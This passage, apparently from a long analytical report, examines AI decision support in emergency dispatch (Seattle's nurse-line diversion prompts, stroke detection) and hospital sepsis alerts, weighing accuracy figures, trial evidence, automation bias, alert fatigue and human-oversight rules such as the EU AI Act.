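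In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026), Wilson, Roach and colleagues also consider where in the dispatcher's work advice arrives. They observed the two-person team in Wales that monitors nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and sends specialist critical care crews to about 15 of them. They cite Copenhagen as a case in which an impressive algorithm failed to improve decisions, and recommend studying the work before building any tool. They identified three main decision steps and judged the first to be the most promising place for unobtrusive help. The proposal is well informed, but nobody has built the tool yet.

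### Alerts for stroke

Developers are now trying the same approach on stroke, where the brain loses its blood supply or bleeds, and treatment also has to start quickly. A Danish study of 3,546 patients, *Associations between emergency call stroke triage and pre-hospital delay*, found that dispatchers recognised 74.6% of the strokes. The delay before reaching hospital was about 33 minutes shorter for patients whose stroke they recognised, after adjustment for age, severity and other factors. Some of that difference may still be because obvious strokes are easier for everyone to deal with quickly.

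Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023), in *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*, tested a Danish model on past calls. A review, *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls*, reports that the model detected 63.0% of strokes, compared with 52.7% for the call-takers. It also gave fewer false alarms for each true one, with a positive predictive value of 24.9% against 17.1%. This is more promising than the result in Copenhagen, where the cardiac arrest software detected more cases but also raised more false alarms.

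In Norway, *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that combines the words of the call with the patient's medical history and prescriptions. It had a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 79.6%, and it detected 9 of 14 strokes that the operators had missed. In the test, 23% of the calls were strokes, so about 54% of the alerts were true. But each year the centre in Bergen handles around 56,000 medical calls, and its region has about 650 diagnosed strokes. Even if all those patients called, fewer than 5% of the alerts would be true, and operators would see about 30 false ones a day. Iversen and colleagues have not yet tuned the model's threshold. Raising it would reduce the false alerts, but the model would miss more strokes.

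## AI prompts on medical 911 calls in Seattle

Seattle also uses software from Corti, the Danish company behind the Copenhagen alerts, but the Seattle prompts encourage dispatchers to send less help rather than more. Since December 2023, the software has analysed every medical call to the city's 911 line. When it classes a call as minor, a message on the dispatcher's screen suggests transferring the caller to a nurse by phone instead of sending an ambulance straight away. The Seattle Fire Department, whose dispatchers take these calls, introduced the prompts without telling callers and without a public review. It confirmed this only in late May 2026, two months after a newspaper started asking, according to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026).

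### From checking old calls to prompting on live ones

Corti tested its cardiac arrest detection on Seattle calls before the pandemic, and in 2019 the Fire Department agreed to share 911 calls to train the company's models. At first the department used the AI only to check completed calls, because its staff could review just a small share of them. It later began using live prompts, but only on the nurse line. Fire chief Harold Scoggins has said that the prompts depend on the caller's words, pace and tone.

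In Lavin's *AI-Assisted 911 Call Diversion*, a conference session, a Corti manager described training such models on a centre's own procedures and past calls. If the training data record only what dispatchers decided, the software learns to copy those decisions, including the bad ones. To learn which callers were safe to divert, it would need data on what happened to them afterwards.

The nurse line opened in 2022. American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs it from Texas. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a video appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. But an ambulance that a nurse orders is exempt from the city's time standards. Beekman reported in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that callers can wait hours for one and that the city doesn't track how long they wait.

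### Why advice to send less help is riskier

A wrong cardiac arrest alert costs an unnecessary ambulance trip, while a wrong nurse-line prompt may leave a seriously ill person waiting.

| | Cardiac arrest alert | Nurse-line prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the dispatcher follows it | Patient gets CPR sooner | Ambulance stays free for someone else |
| Wrong, and the dispatcher follows it | Needless ambulance | Ill patient may wait for hours |
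| Right, and the dispatcher ignores it | Patient may die | Needless ambulance |
| Wrong, and the dispatcher ignores it | No harm | No harm |

In Copenhagen, following the alerts was worthwhile if recognising an arrest did at least 28 times as much good as a needless ambulance did harm. Suppose the ratio is reversed in Seattle, so that wrongly diverting a patient does 28 times as much harm as correctly diverting one does good. Under the break-even rule, a dispatcher should then follow a prompt only if it is more than about 97% likely to be right, since 28/(1 + 28) is about 0.97. The figure of 28 is only an illustration, because most wrongly diverted patients won't be in cardiac arrest, but any large ratio gives a high threshold.

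Even a figure of 97% could be misleading, because most people who call about something that sounds minor do have a minor problem. If 98 in every 100 did, software that picked among them at random would be right 98% of the time, but 20 of every 1,000 callers it diverted would be seriously ill. A high accuracy figure would mean little unless the department also reported how many of the seriously ill callers the software had wrongly flagged.

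Mistakes are also harder to notice. An ambulance crew sent to someone who doesn't need it finds out on arrival, but if a dispatcher wrongly diverts someone, the patient may get worse at home and the dispatcher may never hear about it. For these errors, which matter most, dispatchers lack the feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition depends on.

In the system's favour, the nurse is a second check and can still order an ambulance, although this helps much less if the ambulance takes hours. And a dispatcher who ignores a prompt sends help as before, so relying too little on the prompts is fairly safe for the caller.

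Dispatchers can be right to hold back an ambulance, because one sent to a sprained ankle is unavailable for a while to another patient who may need it. But the benefit is spread over people who haven't called yet, and the caller bears the risk without knowing that the dispatcher received a prompt from software.

### What the department has reported

The best-known result came from a press release in which Corti (2024) quoted Michael Sayre, the Fire Department's medical director, as saying the prompts had led to over 50% more referrals to nurse lines. In May 2026, a department spokesperson corrected the increase to 32%.

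If the number of calls stayed about the same, a 32% rise in referrals to the nurse line means roughly one in four of the callers now diverted (32 in every 132) would previously have got an ambulance. The safety of the prompts depends mainly on how those callers fared, and the department has published nothing about them. The nurse line was less than two years old when the prompts began, so referrals might have risen anyway.

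The department introduced the prompts to make dispatchers more consistent, because some were using the nurse line much more readily than others. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that this hadn't happened, but he said that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and should next switch it on for more serious calls.

That is hard to accept on the published evidence. The prompts probably changed what dispatchers did, since referrals rose, but the rise doesn't show that patients were as safe as before. Beekman reports that the department had no figures to share on whether the AI had improved outcomes. A wrong diversion would do more harm on more serious calls, so the department would need better evidence than it has now.

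### The case for the prompts and the case against

The department mainly argues that it has too few ambulances for the number of calls. In KIRO 7's *'Humans must be in the loop'* (2026), Scoggins described a "rapidly rising call load" and called the nurse line a tool to help with it. Officials describe their approach as conservative because the prompts are advisory and dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring them. Corti says its software supports dispatchers, who make every decision under the department's own protocols. The company also says it doesn't own the Seattle data and can't use it to train models for other customers.

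These are reasonable points. A busy dispatcher may well forget that the nurse line is an option, and a reminder adds little work. Corti's contracts, at about $260,000 a year, would also be cheap if they freed many ambulances for people who needed them.

Most of the critics Beekman interviewed complain that nobody outside the department can tell whether the AI used on 911 calls is working. They don't oppose its use in principle. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said it wasn't clear whether the system was good or bad. Ryan Calo, a law professor there, argued that a person wrongly routed away from an ambulance has a right to know how it happened. Callers also can't choose a different emergency number.

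Critics also point to the city's own rules. Seattle never assessed the call prompts under its ordinance requiring reviews of surveillance technology. The City of Seattle's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Program* promises public documentation and continuing evaluation of accuracy, but the prompts had neither when the newspaper started asking about them.

Information about the system was public, but most callers would not have seen it. Corti advertised its work in Seattle for years, and The Urbanist, a local news site, mentioned a Fire Department test of Corti in an article about the city's AI pilots.

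### Pamela Hogan and the August impact assessment

Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 in 2022, and a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. According to a lawsuit by her estate, she waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, although she called back several times, and died without receiving care. AMR settled the suit in the summer of 2026. The live AI prompts began in December 2023, so they can't have played any part in her death.

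Her case still matters to the argument about AI because it shows what can happen to a patient after a bad transfer. The contract terms that allowed such a long wait are still in force, so more transfers will expose more people to that risk, whether a person or a computer suggests them.

The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated 31 August, covers a note-taking app called Corti Assistant. A reader could easily mistake the document for the missing review of the call prompts. Ambulance crews use the app on a phone or tablet to transcribe their conversation with a patient. They correct the transcript, a language model extracts the medical details, and the crew checks those before pasting them into the patient's record. A trial of the app was due to run for at least six months from August 2026.

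Ambulance crews must tell patients about the AI note-taking app where they can, and patients may refuse it, although they had no such choice about the AI that helped decide whether to send an ambulance. The app is probably less dangerous than the AI used in that decision, because the crew can see the patient and correct a mistake on the spot.

### The September hearing and the 2019 warning

In September 2026 the City Council's public safety committee questioned Scoggins and other officials. Scoggins stressed that dispatchers, not the AI, decide where to send a call. When councilmember Bob Kettle raised the untracked waits, Scoggins said tracking them was AMR's responsibility because these lower-level calls were "now out of our system". Kettle wanted the city to track the waits and consider time limits, which some other cities already have. AMR would have to agree, and it had signed a new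 five-year contract the year before.

Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI, but gave no details. It would help to know who is doing the evaluation, because Sayre, the programme's most prominent advocate, and several of its critics are all professors at the university.

*Data system gives EMS leaders real-time insight into 911 response* (University of Washington Department of Emergency Medicine, 2026) describes a new system that links Seattle's dispatch data to ambulance crews' records. The evaluators may be able to use it to see how ill some diverted patients turned out to be. But patients whom no crew examined have no such record, so the evaluators would need AMR's data or would have to contact those patients directly.

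In November, reporters revealed that a technology officer in Seattle's government had warned the Fire Department in 2019, long before the prompts went live, that experimenting with AI on medical calls could lead to unfair treatment of some groups (The Daily Chronicle, *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*, 2026). She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but almost none appear to have been followed. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that her memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, and that experts now want the department to suspend the system until a public evaluation is complete.

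The memo predicted bias but did not find it, and no published test shows whether Seattle's prompts are biased. The worry is still plausible. The Copenhagen software also struggled with some callers' speech, but when it misunderstood a caller, it gave no alert and the dispatcher carried on as usual. In Seattle, a misunderstanding could produce a prompt to divert the caller, for example if the software missed the one alarming word in a sentence. Misunderstandings could also send some groups more ambulances than they need. The department could test for bias by comparing error rates across groups of callers, which is the kind of check its technology officer had in mind.

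A suspension would protect callers from bad prompts, but it would return some minor calls to the ambulance queue and produce no new evidence. It might be better to hide the prompt on a random half of calls, as the Copenhagen researchers did, and have doctors review what happened to patients in both halves. The city would first need to start tracking nurse-line waits. If it won't, the case for suspension is strong, because nobody will be able to tell whether the prompts are doing harm.

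### Does the dispatcher really decide?

Officials have answered most questions about the AI by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. This is formally true, since dispatchers can ignore a prompt without penalty. Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates told Beekman that this protection matters because rewarding dispatchers for agreeing with the AI would weaken their judgement.

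The prompts did not make dispatchers more consistent, which is some of the best evidence that dispatchers use their own judgement. If they all took a similar mix of calls and followed every prompt, they would divert callers at nearly the same rate, but they evidently don't. The downside is that a caller's chance of getting an ambulance still depends partly on who answers the phone.

But advice can influence people even when they have the final say, as it did the pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator. If the prompts caused even part of the 32% increase, some callers went to the nurse line because of the software, even though a person pressed the button each time.

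Dispatchers can correct a bad prompt only if they can recognise it. It would help them to know which part of the call triggered the prompt and to have time to ask another question. They would also need to hear how diverted patients fared. The department could quite easily measure its dispatchers' independence by tracking how often they reject prompts and whether they reject bad ones more often than good ones. Without those figures, the department can say that dispatchers are responsible for the decisions, but not how good those decisions are.

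### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats this kind of software as "high-risk", a category that includes AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set their priority, and triage emergency patients. The Act makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence decisions. A company could argue that an optional prompt qualifies, but that would be hard to defend if the company also advertised that the prompt led to a large rise in diversions.

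Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias.

Awareness of automation bias is a fairly weak safeguard. Skitka's students followed many of the aid's wrong instructions even after hearing an explanation of the bias. An ambulance service could meet the wording of Article 14 with a good training course and still have dispatchers who follow bad prompts.

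Other parts of the Act may matter more here. Organisations that use high-risk AI to help make decisions about people must tell those people they are doing so. Public bodies must also assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Seattle did not notify the people affected by its call prompts or assess the prompts' effect on fundamental rights.

The EU AI Act covers AI sold or used in the EU, so it doesn't bind Seattle. Its high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses like this one.

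### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules like Article 14 can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for a person to supervise a government algorithm. Green argues that people mostly can't do this, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also objects that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because they seem to solve the problem. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

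Green would put the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review this justification and approve or reject it.

Seattle fits his description closely. When asked about the software, officials talked about the dispatcher. At the September hearing, councilmember Rob Saka welcomed that humans remained "in the loop", although nobody had presented evidence on how well they catch the software's mistakes. If a transfer that the software prompted ends badly, a dispatcher who had a few seconds to decide could easily take the blame for a system that managers chose.

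Still, Green's first objection can be taken too far. People who are bad at catching an algorithm's errors can still contribute. A dispatcher, for example, may notice a frightened voice in the background that the software doesn't account for. The evidence is mixed even within ambulance dispatch. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers who overrode the software usually made things worse, which supports Green, but they also did better with the software than without it.

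A second reply is that the European rules don't rely on oversight alone, because the Act also requires developers to manage risks, test accuracy and keep records. This answers part of the objection, but developers of emergency-call systems generally assess their own compliance, so a weak system could still get through.

Seattle had more than two years of live calls on which to gather evidence about its AI prompts. It is fair to ask why AI should face a test that existing practice did not, since dispatchers were already using the nurse line inconsistently and never had to prove publicly that their unaided decisions were safe. Waiting for proof could also delay a tool that helps. These are reasons to gather evidence quickly, but they don't justify doing without it. Green's remedy seems right for advice that withholds help, where mistakes are serious and the person making them may never find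 out. The remedy would probably be excessive for a prompt that only suggests asking one more question.

### AI elsewhere in 911 centres

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports a December 2026 survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, which found that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. This figure includes centres that are only evaluating AI and may not have used it on any calls. Respondents thought that AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human workers. Seattle's prompts go beyond these routine tasks because they affect who gets an ambulance.

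The 911 agencies for Snohomish and Kitsap counties, near Seattle, recently put AI voice agents on their non-emergency lines, and Snohomish also uses an AI assistant on emergency calls. A voice agent can spare staff a lot of routine work. But some people will ring the non-emergency number with a real emergency, perhaps because they don't want to make a fuss, and the agent has to recognise this and pass them on. If it fails to, there may be no person listening who could notice the mistake.

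New Orleans appears to have gone further. The website compliancehub.wiki (2026) reports that an AI voice agent has answered one category of the city's 911 calls since 2023, and that callers were never told. Officials confirmed this on 6 August 2026, after a widely shared social media post about it. The previous summer, Karl Fasold, who runs the parish's 911 district, had joined a conference panel on AI in emergency call centres, according to APCO's *Artificial Intelligence Integration in 9-1-1 Centers* (2025), so the profession was openly discussing the technology well before the city told its residents. When an AI answers first, it is also harder to assure callers that a dispatcher makes the decisions.

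## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

A sepsis alert calls for more care for a patient who is already in hospital, and the nurse or doctor who receives it can go and look at the patient. Seattle's prompts, by contrast, can lead a dispatcher to send less help to someone nobody has examined. Some sepsis alerts seem to help, but the software's accuracy is a poor guide to which ones.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it mainly with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports about 1.7 million adult hospitalisations for sepsis in the US each year, and links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* gives a larger figure, an 8% drop in survival per hour of delay. Early sepsis is easy to miss because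 its signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses.

### How the software scores a patient

A sepsis model uses data that staff and machines have already entered in the patient's electronic record. One of the most widely installed models comes from Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic record software to hospitals. Its current version uses the patient's age, diagnoses, blood tests, vital signs, nursing assessments, medicines and procedures. The first version, released in 2018, gave each item a fixed weight and combined them into one score. The revised version, from 2022, adds up the results of many small decision trees. Both were trained on past patients' data and recalculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. If the score passes a threshold, staff get an alert.

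### The first Epic model at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using it. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations studied, about 7%.

Researchers usually judge such a model by its discrimination, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. This measure is also called the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, well below what the company had reported.

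| First Epic model at Michigan | |
|---|---|
| Hospitalisations with an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sensitivity | 33% (843 of 2,552 sepsis cases) |
| Specificity | 83% |
| Positive predictive value | 12% (843 of 6,971 alerts) |

The model flagged 18% of patients and missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. It still did better than chance, since flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught only 18% of the cases. Of the 843 sepsis patients the model caught, all but 183 had already received antibiotics in time. A hospital would therefore have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to reach one whose treatment was late.

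Some of the gap between Michigan's figures and Epic's comes from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but said its definition relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be useful to patients. The model's performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROC values from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

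### TREWS and the three-hour comparison

The usual example of a successful sepsis alert is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which learned from patient data. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it with nurses and intensive care doctors. In a study that Adams and colleagues published in 2022, TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics.

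*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the other patients. The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies that roughly 14% of the first group died and 18% of the second. Patients with promptly confirmed alerts also had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner, according to the AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*.

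All 6,877 of those patients had an alert, so this doesn't show that TREWS saved lives. The study compared fast responses with slow ones, and nobody assigned the response times at random. Staff may confirm an alert sooner when the case is clear, and clear cases are easier to treat correctly. A doctor who already suspected sepsis would confirm the alert at once, and would have ordered antibiotics without it. Slow confirmation may also be a sign of an overwhelmed team, as Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out, and an overwhelmed team probably gives worse care in other ways. The researchers described the result as an association. They adjusted for how ill the patients were and how they presented, but a medical record contains little about how busy the ward was.

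*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts the failure of Epic's model with TREWS, which it credits with reducing mortality in what it calls a trial, and suggests that designing the system with clinicians was a major reason. That may be right, but the two studies measured different things. The Michigan study measured how well Epic's model distinguished patients with sepsis from everyone else. The TREWS study compared patients by how quickly staff responded to the alert, and included only patients with sepsis whom the system had correctly flagged, so it did not measure false alerts. If researchers had run the same comparison on the Epic model's 843 correct alerts, they might well have found that patients did better there too when staff responded quickly.

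### What randomised trials have found

A better test is to decide at random which patients or wards get alerts. Few researchers have measured what happens to patients at all. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of machine-learning systems for emergency care, found that only three of its 11 studies had looked at real clinical outcomes. Four randomised trials stand out:

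| Setting | Intervention | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One US emergency department, 598 patients with sepsis | Epic's alert, plus a message to a pharmacist | Median 2.3 hours to antibiotics | 3.0 hours |
| One Thai emergency department, 574 patients with sepsis | Machine-learning alert | 68.4% had antibiotics within an hour | 60.1% |
| 45 wards in Saudi Arabia, about 60,000 patients | Rule-based alert | Lower mortality in hospital at 90 days | Higher |
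| 1,377 patients with suspected sepsis whose care was at risk of falling behind | Reminder to the clinician's pager | 22.7% had all the recommended early care | 17.1% |

The first trial, which ran from August to December 2019, tested Epic's own warnings, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. This must have been the first version of the model, which did badly at Michigan that year. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of hospital in the following four weeks, a median of 24.1 against 22.5. An unimpressive model can evidently speed up treatment if its alerts reach the right person. The pharmacist may have made most of the difference, because the trial didn't test the alert and the pharmacist message separately. It also analysed only patients who had sepsis, so it can't show how many others received antibiotics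 they didn't need.

The Thai trial, by Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024), assigned patients in clusters rather than individually. Its model had a much better AUROC of 0.93, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Staff were already fast, so there was little to gain. The share of patients treated within three hours rose from 89.0% to 94.5%, so most of the benefit probably went to the minority who would otherwise have waited much longer.

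The Saudi alert had the strongest result for survival and used the simplest software. It followed a fixed rule, the older type of automation, and went off when a patient had at least two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state. The alert ran silently on every ward at first, and the researchers switched it on for a few wards at a time in random order. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) summarises the outcome as significantly lower mortality. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the hospitals also trained ward staff in how to respond, and both the nurse and the physician had to acknowledge each alert. The trial ran from 2019 to 2021, so wards had the alert mostly in the later months, when the pandemic was changing who was in hospital. The analysis had to separate the alert's effect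 from other changes over time, which is hard in such a period. Critical Care Reviews adds that any gain must outweigh the harm from false positives and unnecessary antibiotics.

In the pager trial, *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, reminders improved care but not survival. With reminders, 8.4% of patients died, compared with 8.3% without. These similar death rates are weak evidence against reminders. Only about six more patients in every hundred received complete care. Even if complete care halved a patient's risk of dying, overall mortality would have fallen by about 0.2 percentage points, and a trial of this size couldn't reliably detect a change of less than about four percentage points.

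*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies of 19,580 patients and found that alert systems were associated with lower mortality and faster treatment. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, gives the reduction in the risk of death as 19% (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). But hospitals often introduce alerts along with other improvements to sepsis care, and before-and-after studies can't separate their effects. A larger trial, listed by Veeva as *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, may help to settle who should get the alert. Researchers randomly assigned 25,668 patients to have alerts go to their nurse, their prescriber, both or neither. The trial has finished, but its results don't appear to have been published.

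### The revised Epic model

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using Epic's revised model, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still ran the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare them fairly, the researchers set the thresholds at each site so that each model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

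| Range across the four health systems | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The revised model was better at every site, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged still didn't have sepsis. The threshold score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though each site had tuned the model to its own past patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

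The 60% figure also somewhat overstates the share of sepsis cases the model catches. The model isn't reliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before one was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there (60% of the remaining 70%).

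Wong and colleagues did not test whether the revised model reduces deaths.

### Models that learn from clinicians' suspicion

When a model uses a patient's whole record, its data include what doctors have done. A doctor who orders antibiotics or a blood culture, which tests the blood for bacteria, probably already suspects an infection. If the model learns that these orders tend to precede sepsis, it will raise a patient's score after the doctor has acted. This counts as a correct prediction in a test on old records, but on the ward the doctor learns nothing new from it. The Copenhagen software may have had a similar problem, because it analysed the dispatcher's own questions.

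The first Epic model used antibiotics as one of its predictors. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in 63% when it used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% when it used only data from before they ordered a blood culture. These percentages look like AUROC values, since the same article says the model missed two-thirds of cases in practice. If so, the model was barely better than chance when a warning would have been most useful.

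Researchers can check whether a model is copying doctors by counting only the scores it gave before clinicians first acted on suspected sepsis. Wong and colleagues did this for the revised model, using the earliest order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test (another blood test for suspected sepsis) as the cutoff. The AUROC dropped only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it caught, the model was typically ahead of the clinicians by 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site. So the revised model doesn't seem to be mainly copying doctors.

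This check can't remove a subtler version of the problem. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore help create the case it predicted, and a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised doesn't count as a miss. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably when the sites switched models, which is somewhat reassuring, but all four sites had already been using alerts from the old model.

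The same question applies to a product from Bayesian Health that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared on 30 April 2026. It monitors all adult patients continuously and displays "Sepsis Risk High" when it detects danger. CIDRAP reports the company's claim that this is the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. However, its 115 inputs include medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice, so it could also be picking up clinicians' suspicion. An earlier product, Sepsis ImmunoScore, avoids this problem by scoring a patient only once, after a doctor has suspected sepsis and ordered a blood culture. The FDA assessed whether the new device was "substantially equivalent" to ImmunoScore, which is a lower standard than showing that it saves lives.

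### False alerts and alert fatigue

A model that sounds accurate can still wear out staff with false alerts. With the revised Epic model, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. By the break-even rule, acting on such an alert is worthwhile only if it does at least 20 to 34 times as much good when the alert is true as harm when it is false. A quick look at the patient easily passes this test, but giving antibiotics straight away may not, so it makes sense for an alert to trigger a check first. Wong and colleagues suggest a bedside screen by a nurse. They also recommend silencing repeat alerts for a patient for some hours, which reduces interruptions but leaves most of the remaining alerts false.

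*Alert fatigue* is the tendency of people who receive many false alerts to respond less to all alerts, including the true ones. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. That rate alone doesn't show whether staff were filtering alerts skilfully or neglecting them dangerously. At Michigan only 12% of alerts were true, so staff who could pick those out might ignore nearly nine in ten alerts without missing a true one. Staff who ignored 87% of alerts at random would miss about 87% of the true ones. Albert Wu, a co-author of the TREWS study, told the AMA that "false alarms undermine confidence", and thought that most earlier systems had been wrong much more often than right.

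Fatigue takes time to develop, and most trials aren't designed to detect it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials of people making decisions with an algorithm's help. Only 51 had examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or lingered after its removal. They propose splitting the total effect into two parts:

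total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is what the advice does for someone seeing it for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference that earlier exposure makes. A sepsis alert might have a large immediate benefit that fatigue gradually cancels, and a short trial would measure only the benefit. Wang and Baiocchi also show that trials can mislead when the same people decide both the cases with advice and the cases without it. Staff get only half the usual number of alerts, so they may tire of them more slowly than in normal use. The US trial of Epic's alert randomised patients within one emergency department, so it probably had this weakness. The Saudi design is less exposed to it because whole wards switched to using the alert.

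### How clinicians weigh an alert against their own examination

Researchers know little about what doctors do when an alert seems to conflict with the patient's condition. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* draws on interviews with 20 clinicians who used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital and could compare it with the rule-based pop-up it had replaced. The study concludes that clinicians take up such a system when they can work with it as a partner. This is plausible, but all 20 used TREWS in their daily work, so the study could easily have missed colleagues who had given up on it. People's accounts of their own decisions are also unreliable, as the pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire showed.

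The pager trial suggests that clinicians don't simply obey reminders. Although they already suspected sepsis and the reminder concerned care that guidelines recommend, they placed the full set of orders for only 29.6% of patients, compared with 21.1% without a reminder. Some will have had good reasons, such as a patient with heart failure who might not tolerate a large volume of fluid. Others may have been busy, and the trial's figures don't separate these cases.

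The FDA states that clinicians should not use Bayesian Health's flag alone to decide whether a patient has sepsis. The device lists the clinical factors that may have contributed to each flag, which the Copenhagen alerts didn't do. A nurse who sees a fast heart rate on the list can check whether the patient has just walked back from the bathroom. The list may help less if it mostly repeats what the nurse already knows. Experiments on explanations in other settings have had mixed results.

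To find out how well clinicians weigh these alerts, a hospital could record their judgement before and after each one, as Schemmer and colleagues did in their study of hotel reviews. TREWS already prompts clinicians to confirm its alerts, but a confirmation doesn't show whether they suspected sepsis beforehand.

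## Facts or instructions: icing warnings and trauma care

A sepsis alert warns staff that a patient may be in danger but usually leaves them to choose the treatment, while TCAS orders a pilot to climb or descend. Designers call a screen that describes the situation a *status display* and one that recommends an action a *command display*. The flight director that may have misled the Air France copilot was a command display.

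With a command display, the user doesn't have to work out what to do from a diagnosis, but working it out is also a chance to notice a mistake. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, found that wrong advice hurt pilots' performance less when it came from a status display. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, seem to have found the opposite in trauma care, where AI significantly improved decisions only when it included recommendations.

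### Ice on the wing or the tail

Ice can stall an aircraft's wing or its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. Pilots need to know which has stalled, because the recoveries are almost opposite. For a stalled wing, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. For a stalled tailplane, the pilot pulls the nose up and retracts the flaps. Pilots usually can't see the tailplane, but *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that 93% of the 386 pilots who answered a survey of regional airlines said they detected ice mainly by looking for it.

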